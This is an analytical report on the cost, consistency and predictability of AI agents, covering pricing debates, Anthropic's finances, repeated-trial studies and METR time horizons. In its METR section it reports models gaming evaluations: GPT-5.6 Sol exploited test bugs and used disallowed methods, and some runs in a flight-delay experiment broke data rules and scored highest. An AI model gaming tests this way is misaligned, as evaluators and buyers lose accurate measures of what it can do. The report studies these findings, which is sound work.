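The philosopher Toby Ord argues that progress at the frontier is becoming expensive. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he found that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs, helps mainly by enabling models to benefit from longer reasoning. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use.

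Two months later, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* looked at what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. Ord used a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grew as METR let it spend more on each task, and divided the cost by the time horizon at each level of spending. Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its cheapest, but $13 an hour where its performance began to level off. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks. For two-hour tasks it cost $120 an hour, the same as a human software engineer. At its full time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour.

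Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use would fall further behind METR's trend. He was cautious about the absolute figures because METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of an older model, o1, and those estimates might be several times too high.

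His method can also overstate the hourly cost by mixing tasks of different lengths. Suppose that raising the spending limit from $5 to $40 per task lets a model finish a few eight-hour tasks, which lifts its 50 percent time horizon to two hours. Dividing $40 by two hours gives $20 an hour, even if the model does a typical two-hour task for $2. The estimate is too high because it divides the cost of the long tasks by the shorter horizon.

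Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, mainly about the first essay. He agreed that harder tasks often need more steps, and that the cost per use can be high at first. But every model in Ord's cost comparison was among the best available when it came out, so the comparison could not show how much cheaper the same ability later became. Denain estimated that this cost falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, the same range that Gundlach and colleagues found. He also doubted Ord's estimate that matching the effect of 100 times more reasoning takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord had read it off OpenAI charts with few data points and no numbers on the computing axis, and developers have probably made this kind of training more efficient since.

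Ord and Denain agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Ord had already written that buyers might have to wait for a new ability to become affordable, and Denain accepts that it may start out expensive. What they dispute is how long the wait will be and whether it will grow. If the cost falls by the same factor every year, then:

wait in years = ln(first cost ÷ affordable cost) ÷ ln(yearly fall)

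An ability that first costs ten times what a buyer will pay becomes affordable in about a year and five months if its cost falls fivefold a year, and in a year if it falls tenfold. The wait grows only if each new generation's initial cost rises relative to human pay. If the ratio of initial cost to human pay tripled every year, and costs still fell fivefold a year, the wait would lengthen by about eight months a year.

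Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* isolates the ratio of model cost to human cost. A model that does a ten-hour task for ten times the cost of a one-hour task is no less economical, because a person would also charge ten times as much. Ord's conclusion holds only if model cost rises as a fraction of human cost. His evidence for that rise is one chart of a few models with uncertain prices, while several price studies support the fall that Denain relies on. The evidence therefore better supports a short wait for lower prices after each advance than a growing one, though buyers who need new abilities on release day will still pay a high price.

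### Can sellers afford these prices?

Whether the price cuts of 2026 can continue depends on how much of them came from lower production costs and how much from margins, which sellers can give up only once. Comparing a seller's margin before and after a cut helps separate the two. If a seller with a 70 percent margin halves its price, an unchanged margin means its costs have also halved, while a drop to 40 percent means its costs have stayed the same.

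The details of a price cut can suggest whether it came from lower costs or a lower margin. OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent five weeks after announcing it. Engineers are unlikely to have made the same model five times cheaper to run in that time, so much of the cut probably came out of the margin. Woolf also shows an OpenAI chart on which Luna, at its old price, would have offered less quality for the cost than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic, by contrast, said it priced Opus 5.5 lower because the model "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5". A company can maintain a price cut that reflects lower production costs.

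Margins are a more direct test. Nishball and colleagues estimated in May that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38 to over 70 percent since the start of the year. That implies that production costs fell from 62 cents to under 30 cents per dollar of sales. Unless Anthropic's average price per token more than doubled, its cost per token must have fallen. Nishball and colleagues also predicted that competition would not reduce the leading companies' margins, because none of them could produce enough tokens for the whole market. The price cuts that began in July make that prediction look much too confident.

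Anthropic's third-quarter accounts became public on November 2, when it filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in preparation for selling shares. Rijo reports revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones, and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

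Sacra, which researches private companies, compared Anthropic's revenue with its spending on computing and infrastructure. The table adds figures for the same quarter of 2025, based on the 382 percent rise in that spending reported in MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

| | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
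| Computing and infrastructure | $2.0 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $0.68 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

The spending also covers training and research, so the last row is not a gross margin. But the row does not support Phillips's claim that costs exceed what companies can charge, at least for Anthropic. The company took in far more per dollar of computing than a year earlier, although less than in the previous quarter.

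Price cuts caused only a small part of that last decline. Together with contractual discounts, they reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is 3 or 4 percent of sales. However, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Opus 5.5 eight days before the quarter ended, so most of the effect of their lower prices will appear in later accounts.

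Observers disagree about whether Anthropic is profitable. Before the third-quarter figures came out, Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it was, because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of the year. Its large net losses came mostly from a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares. MarketWatch points out that Anthropic made an operating profit in only one of the last seven quarters. Each is right by its own measure, and both measures are more relevant to token prices than the revaluation of the notes.

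Future commitments are a bigger uncertainty than past losses. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Another $377.7 billion is due by the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year, and the rest by 2045. If the company needs three times its present revenue by the end of 2030 and its average token price halves every year, it would have to sell 48 times as many tokens in four years, multiplying its sales by about 2.6 each year. The industry's token counts have recently grown much faster than that, but Ramp's data show that usage can rise without bringing in more money.

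If sales fell short, token prices would not necessarily rise. Anthropic would have to pay for the reserved chips whether or not it used them, so it would be better off selling tokens cheaply than leaving chips idle. Investors would bear the loss first, and customers might suffer later if the company could afford fewer new models. A chip shortage is more likely to raise prices. It has already raised Anthropic's costs, and the company told investors that its own long-term capacity would replace the expensive short-term contracts.

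### Cheap output and the cost of checking it

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its employees' work. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and the graders apply the standards Epoch expects of its staff. When the researcher Anson Ho first tried this in February 2026, the models failed every task, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65 percent on average.

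A second round in November covered six models, including newer versions of both. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were nearly level on Epoch AI's index of standard tests. A buyer relying on that index would have expected them to need about the same amount of correction.

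The time spent correcting a model's output can affect the total cost more than the price of the tokens. Suppose a draft report from one model costs $2 and takes an analyst, paid $75 an hour, four hours to check and repair, while a draft from another model costs $20 and takes two hours. The finished report costs $302 with the cheaper model and $170 with the more expensive one.

Having another model do the checking would save the analyst's time, but Hong found in the staff tasks that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. A company that used them as reviewers could therefore end up approving faulty work.

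## Repeated trials: how consistently models behave

An employer can safely check less of a model's work only if the model performs well consistently. A test that runs each task once cannot measure consistency, so researchers have begun to repeat tasks and count how often the outcome changes. In the broadest study of this kind, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models' accuracy rose steadily over that period, but their overall reliability rose only a little.

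### How the Princeton study worked

The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and succeeds if the booking database ends in the correct state. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. The team switched off sampling for models that allowed it. They also reworded the instructions (one reworded GAIA question ends "latest census pls"), changed data formats, and made tools fail. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the main measures, with the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

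| Measure | How it works | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2 × success rate − 1)² for each task, averaged over tasks | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency of action types | How similar the mix of actions is between runs | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency of action order | How similar the sequence of actions is between runs | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Resource consistency | Higher when cost and time vary less between runs | 0.68 | 0.81 |
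| Robustness to rewording | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Robustness to faults | Accuracy with tool faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | Chance that a success got higher confidence than a failure (0.5 is guessing) | 0.54 | 0.75 |

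Outcome consistency is 1 for a task that an agent always passes or always fails, and 0 for one that it passes half the time. Suppose an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on every task:

outcome consistency = (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36

chance of passing five runs in a row = 0.8⁵ = 0.33

Another agent always solves the same 80 percent of tasks and always fails the rest. Its average success rate is the same, but its outcome consistency is 1.

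Five runs make an agent look more consistent than it is, because they sometimes agree by chance. If the runs are independent, the expected score is 0.2 plus 0.8 times the true value, so the first agent, whose true value is 0.36, would score about 0.49. Correcting for this lowers all 15 agents' scores, to between about 0.44 and 0.84, but doesn't change their order.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

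The gains in reliability depended on the kind of task. They were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where Princeton University found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. An airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to a completely different search of the open web.

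The overall reliability score is an average of consistency, robustness, and a measure that combines calibration with discrimination. The separate measures are more informative than the overall score because most models were already close to the maximum for robustness, which left a third of the score with little room to rise.

Calibration improved most. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers have become better at training models not to be overconfident, but rising accuracy could account for much of the improvement. An agent that always stated 90 percent confidence would score 0.27 for calibration at the study's lowest accuracy (17 percent) and 0.90 at its highest (80 percent). Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, which is some evidence that stated confidence has also changed.

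Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Even on τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence ratings that were modestly useful for choosing which results to trust. The agents gave these ratings after finishing, which would be too late to prevent an error such as a mistaken refund.

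Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. One agent that solved only 28 percent of tasks scored 0.76 for overall consistency, while the most accurate agent scored 0.77. The researchers think larger models may vary more because they have more ways of doing a task. Another reason is that failing a task every time counts as being consistent. An agent with 17 percent accuracy scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents.

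Most agents coped well with tool faults, although the test may have been easy. The team injected a fault into 20 percent of tool calls. In their published pseudocode, the software around the agent retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30, 50 and then 70 percent, before the agent sees an error. If the real test worked that way, the injected faults reached the agent in only about 2 percent of calls.

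Rewording reduced accuracy more, by up to a quarter. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) found that agents that performed well despite rewording often failed when the task's surroundings changed, for example when the description of a software fault had moved to an issue tracker. Rabanser's team had found agents fairly robust to changed surroundings, but the team mostly changed formats and names, and it accepts that real systems change in more ways.

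They acknowledge other limits too. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the team used only one set of surrounding software for each. Other researchers might choose different measures or combine them differently. Switching off sampling may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that maximize accuracy.

The small number of airline tasks is a further weakness. In a later coding test with 100 tasks, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of tasks created two to ten times as much uncertainty in a model's score as run-to-run variation did. With 26 tasks, the uncertainty from task choice would be about twice as large. The broad finding that reliability lagged behind accuracy is therefore safer than any ranking of individual models.

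### Newer models on harder tasks

The newest models in the Princeton study are from May 2026. Vrdoljak and colleagues tested newer ones in October and gave each model five attempts at changes that experienced engineers had requested in large, unfamiliar programs. An attempt earned full credit only if it met every requirement.

| Model | Average score (percent) | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
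|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | 25 | 1 |

Opus 5.5 could do more of the tasks, while Astra was more likely to repeat a success. Someone who can test several attempts and keep the best would prefer Opus 5.5, but someone who needs the first attempt to work might prefer Astra. These figures probably understate consistency on everyday work, because the tasks were chosen to be difficult for current models.

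Fable 5.1 had the steadiest average from one round of runs to the next, although its results on individual tasks varied most. Ups and downs on different tasks cancel out in an average. *AgentLens* (2026) found the same pattern when it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 coding scenarios. The overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, yet half the scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. A stable benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will get the same result twice on a particular task.

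Other recent tests found similar variation:

- Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents on 108 professional tasks, five times each. Depending on the agent, 18 to 46 percent of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail.
- In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which covers planning problems such as those in logistics, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs but only 14 every time. On the hard tasks, it solved 11 of 34 at least once and a single one every time.
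- *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) repeated scientific tasks with many combinations of model and software. In 42 percent of cases, the same combination finished in some runs and failed to finish in others.

This much variation makes it hard to choose a product from a short trial. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had six pairings of agent and model each try 52 times to improve a program that predicts late flights. Results typically varied more within a pairing than the averages differed between pairings. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing ranked the weaker one higher 28 to 44 percent of the time. A buyer would need roughly 39 to 113 runs of each to tell the agents apart reliably.

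### Why the same request gives different results

Sampling explains only part of the variation between runs. With sampling switched off, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

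The cause was the rounding effect of server load described earlier. When the engineers kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same. With this fix, a set of requests to a smaller model took 55 seconds instead of 26. Some improvements reduced that to 42 seconds.

Small differences between runs matter more in an agent's work than in a short biography, where a different phrase does no harm. An early difference can lead the agent to open a different file, and everything it reads there affects its later steps. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka summarise an earlier study of 60,000 coding runs, in which the standard deviation of the overall score stayed above 1.5 percentage points even with sampling turned off. Runs of the same task diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

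Exact repeatability has been expensive. According to *LLM-42* (2026), when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed it, the whole batch had to use the slower method and output fell by 56 percent. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured output losses of up to 74 percent, which would nearly quadruple the cost per token.

CoRun makes output repeatable with less slowdown than the older fix. It processes each prompt separately, then fills any empty places in the batch with dummy requests while the model writes. This keeps the batch size constant, so the chips can use their normal fast routines. In one test, a step of text generation took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the older fix and 32.6 with CoRun. If the slowdown stays near that level, sellers could offer repeatable output as an affordable option by 2028. Auditors could then reproduce a disputed answer, and engineers could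 replay a failure to look for its cause.

Most users would notice less benefit, because CoRun guarantees the same text only for the same prompt on the same hardware and software. The guarantee doesn't apply when a customer rewords a question, or when an agent reads a web page that has changed since the day before.

### Do errors become more random as models reason longer?

A model can fail by making the same mistake every time or a different one on each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two with a standard statistical method:

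error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is the consistent part of the error and variance is the part that changes between runs. If the right answer to a question is A, a model that always picks B has only bias. A model that picks A, B, C and D about equally often has high variance. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tests included exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned longer or took more actions.

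Hard questions might explain this by causing both long reasoning and erratic answers, so the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer ones were clearly more incoherent but about equally accurate. An unusually long run is therefore a sign that another run might end differently, but little evidence that the answer is wrong.

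Reasoning itself may not cause the randomness. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that models with more room to reason are better at going back and correcting mistakes.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The larger models' answers did not necessarily vary more, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40 and a larger one has an error of 0.20, and variance accounts for 0.10 of each. Incoherence doubles from 25 to 50 percent, although the amount of random error is unchanged.

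Some of the variation in the exam results is also not what users would call random, because the researchers changed the worked examples in the prompt between samples. All the models in that study date from 2025. The newer coding test by Vrdoljak and colleagues offers only loose support. The two models that took the fewest steps, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, also had the smallest spread of scores within a task, but there was no clear pattern among the other five.

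If the finding holds for later models, failures on long jobs will be harder to list in advance. A manager can write a rule for an error that always occurs with foreign invoices, but not for one that turns up in a different place each time. However, repeating the job can remove random errors.

### Paying for consistency with repeated attempts

The simplest way to use repetition is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. If each attempt is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five is right when three, four or five attempts are:

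0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.94

If a model's errors are independent, taking the majority answer from five attempts cuts the error rate from 20 to 6 percent, at five times the cost. Nine attempts would cut it to 2 percent and 21 attempts to 0.1 percent. If the model's price falls by two-thirds each year, 21 attempts will cost less in three years than one does today, so cheaper inference can make models more consistent.

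Hägele and colleagues tested a similar method by averaging up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each exam question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, but the bias did not change, because averaging cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

An average success rate does not show how much this matters. Consider an agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time on four-fifths of its tasks and 20 percent of the time on the rest. Its average is again 80 percent. Taking the majority answer from five attempts raises the success rate to 99.9 percent on the first group but lowers it to 6 percent on the second, where most attempts are wrong. The new average is 81 percent, so the user pays five times as much to gain one percentage point. This agent's outcome consistency is 0.72, well within the range in the Princeton study.

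Real agents seem closer to this example than to the independent one. About 27 percent of Opus 5.5's runs in the ExpertCrowd test earned full credit. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, five attempts would have left about 21 of the 100 tasks unsolved, but they left 53. Similarly, *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, found that failures in one category of tasks recurred on every attempt. In that category, 11 of 13 agents failed every task at least once in three attempts.

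Majority voting also requires answers that can match. Five reports or five versions of a program will all be different, so the user needs another way to pick the best one. If each attempt independently had an 80 percent chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 99.97 percent of the time, and a perfect checker would find it. When Vrdoljak and colleagues counted only each model's best attempt at each task, Opus 5.5's score rose from 67 to 81 percent. But they chose that attempt with the test's own hidden grader, which a customer would not have.

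An imperfect checker can select the wrong attempt. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on how agents could use the data, including the seven with the highest scores. Choosing by score alone would have favoured them. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka first rejected such runs, then kept the best of three, which reliably improved the result.

Repetition is also impractical when actions have lasting effects. A company cannot issue five refunds and keep the most common amount. It could instead have the agent propose each action five times and carry out only the majority choice, or let it practise on a copy of the database. Either would cost more and take longer, and a copy may not include everything that can go wrong in the real system.

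### Will capability make reliability a non-issue?

A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so some people argue that developers should just keep improving accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this would work for a perfectly accurate model but think current models are too far from that point. Their own data give the argument some support, since the six most accurate agents also had the six highest scores for overall reliability. METR's rising 80 percent time horizons likewise suggest that models become steadier at tasks of a fixed length.

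Equally capable models can differ in reliability. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were statistically tied on average score in the ExpertCrowd test, but Astra repeated its success on far more tasks.

The accuracy required also depends on the job. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version of the study, puts the threshold for unsupervised high-stakes work at 99.9 to 99.999 percent. An airline agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would make 100 mistakes daily at 99 percent accuracy, 10 at 99.9 percent, and one every ten days at 99.999 percent. The airline could tolerate 100 misspelled confirmation emails a day, but perhaps not 100 wrong refunds.

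The essay also notes that a straight line through its data would reach perfect reliability in three years. It calls this forecast doubtful because each tenfold cut in failures will probably be about as hard as the last. If going from 90 to 99 percent took three years, for example, reaching 99.9 percent would take another three, which from now means the end of 2032. Two years of data cannot show which curve is right, but the one that levels off is more plausible because a straight line would soon pass 100 percent.

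People also give better models harder work. A company that keeps using agents for the same routine task can expect fewer failures each year, and may be able to stop checking most results before 2033. If it instead gives its agents harder jobs whenever a new model arrives, those jobs will stay near the limit of what the agents can do, where an agent that succeeds once often fails when it repeats the task.

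## Extrapolation and incidents: can behaviour be predicted before release

Repeated trials measure existing models, so forecasts about later models, or about how a new model will behave after release, depend on extrapolation. METR's time horizons are the best-known example of extrapolating between models, and OpenAI has tried to forecast a new model's misbehaviour from real conversations. In July 2026, two incidents surprised even people who study such risks professionally.

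### METR's latest time horizons

METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each task several times. It then fits a curve that relates success to the time a person would need:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^β)

Here h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also gives the formula for the horizon at any other success rate p:

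horizon at p = h × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1 ÷ β)

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column below shows the 80 percent horizon divided by the 50 percent horizon.

| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
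| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

METR first estimated Opus 4.5's 80 percent time horizon at 27 minutes, before it enlarged its set of tasks and corrected a statistical mistake.

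The longest horizons are very uncertain. Only five of the tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so the 95 percent confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimates also depend on the curve METR fits, which predicts that a model will almost never fail a very short task. Models occasionally do, and those few failures flatten the whole curve. METR found that other reasonable curves lower the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and raise the 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent.

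The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR currently estimates that the 50 percent horizon doubles every 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the doubling time after allowing for errors in the human times, including attempts in which people failed, and it changed by less than 10 percent in every version. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects all models alike does not change the growth rate.

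Cheating may be a bigger problem for the trend. METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes illegitimate. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used methods that the tasks disallowed. Its 50 percent horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. In the autumn, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

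A careful forecaster can be wrong even with a good trend line. In January 2026, when the record 50 percent horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance that it would be above about 40 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra had given a lot of weight to the doubling time since 2019, which was longer than the recent one.

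### Ord's constant chance of failure

Most employers need a success rate well above 80 percent. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and one broken task could distort the result. Anyone estimating that horizon has to make an assumption about how failures accumulate over a task.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the half-life that Stakenborg's cost formula uses. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, with minutes measured by a person's working time. A long task is then like a chain of steps, any of which can end the attempt. Success falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

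success rate = 0.5^(task length ÷ h)

This equation gives a task length of 0.32 × h at an 80 percent success rate and 0.0145 × h at 99 percent, which is about one sixty-ninth of the 50 percent horizon. An agent that can do a 69-hour task half the time could therefore do a one-hour task 99 percent of the time.

The horizon must double 6.1 times to grow 69-fold, which takes about 2.2 years at 129 days per doubling (1.7 to 2.6 years across METR's interval). If Ord's assumption is right, a later model will complete tasks of a given length 99 percent of the time about two years after a model first completes them half the time. Reaching 80 percent would take only seven months.

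METR's figures fit this poorly. All six ratios in the table are below 0.32, and most are about half that. METR's curve could explain part of the difference. If Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon were 35 percent lower and its 80 percent horizon twice as high, its ratio would rise from 0.10 to 0.30. But that combines the largest corrections METR found in each direction.

Stronger evidence against a constant chance of failure comes from Hamilton (2026), who fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the chance change during the task:

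success rate = 0.5^((task length ÷ h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's formula. If k is below 1, an agent's risk of failing at any moment falls as it works. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and usually close to 0.6. Because of this, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. With k at 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is 0.15 times the 50 percent horizon, which is close to METR's ratios.

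Agents may seem to become steadier as they work only because tasks differ. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that gets through the first hour is probably doing a task it can handle, so it is less likely to fail in the second hour.

The three curves give similar results at 80 percent but very different ones at 99 percent. The table applies them to Mythos Preview, which has a 50 percent horizon of 17.4 hours.

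| Curve | 80 percent horizon | 99 percent horizon | Delay from 50 to 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of failure | 5.6 hours | 15 minutes | 2.2 years |
| METR's curve | 3.1 hours | 3.4 minutes | 2.9 years |
| Hamilton's curve, k = 0.6 | 2.6 hours | 54 seconds | 3.6 years |

In February, Ord compared METR's curve with Hamilton's using earlier data and found that the two curves' 99 percent horizons differed by a factor of 20. METR's curve fitted slightly better, but Ord slightly preferred Hamilton's because it seemed more plausible before seeing the data. Ord concluded that 99 percent horizons are "deeply uncertain".

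If every horizon keeps doubling at METR's rate from the April 2026 level, a model will do eight-hour tasks with 99 percent success in early 2028 assuming a constant chance of failure, late 2028 using METR's curve, or mid-2029 using Hamilton's. However, the 99 percent horizon may not keep to that rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking a person two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. The 99 percent horizon could therefore jump from a few minutes to half an hour and then slow down.

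The decline in the failure rate also changes Stakenborg's estimate of what long tasks cost. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete a 16-hour task once in 256 attempts if the failure rate were constant, but once in about 11 with k at 0.6. At $3 an hour, the cost of a success falls from $12,300 to about $540, well below the $1,600 a person would charge. This assumes that retrying helps, which it would not for tasks like the one-third that GPT-5 failed on every attempt.

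### Horizons in real work

Unlike most office work, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. Naam used models' scores on Epoch AI's index to estimate the horizon METR would have measured for the best model in September, and got 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. This was 133 times the real horizon of about 12 minutes based on OpenAI's data, and 177 times the horizon of about 9 minutes based on Google's.

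Some of that gap may come from tasks that nobody could have done as described, an objection Naam discusses. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. If over 20 percent are impossible, it has no 80 percent horizon, however capable it is. The 26.7-hour figure is also an estimate from other tests, and is beyond the range METR considers reliable.

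It would be hard to explain away a factor of 100 like this, though. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. The dates of 2028 and 2029 are therefore reasonable for well-defined programming tasks that a computer can check, but probably too early for ordinary work.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Time horizons measure whether a model can do a task, but a model that can do it may still do something harmful along the way. Harmful behaviour is often too rare for a small test to reveal. If a tester sends 10,000 requests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A service that handles a million requests a day could then have up to 300 failures a day.

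*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gets more information from the same test by measuring how likely each request was to cause a failure, which it calls the elicitation probability. The forecast uses only the highest of these probabilities, because the few riskiest requests cause most rare failures. The method covers broader kinds of behaviour than earlier work, which forecast the chance of a single specific token in response to artificial prompts.

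A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose that among 10,000 test requests, the hundredth riskiest has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the tenth riskiest one in 100,000, and the riskiest one in 10,000. Each time the tester looks at a group of requests a tenth the size, the risk rises tenfold. If this pattern continues,

highest risk among N requests = highest risk in the test × (N ÷ requests in the test)

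Among a million real requests, the riskiest would therefore have a one-in-100 chance of producing the dangerous answer, although the tester may never have seen such an answer. In practice, this highest risk may rise more slowly or more quickly than the number of requests, so the tester has to estimate the relationship from the riskiest test requests.

The forecast depends on real requests resembling those in the test. A tester who samples ordinary questions can estimate how often ordinary users will encounter problems, but not what will happen when someone gives the model a new tool or leaves it working for a week.

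### OpenAI's simulated deployments

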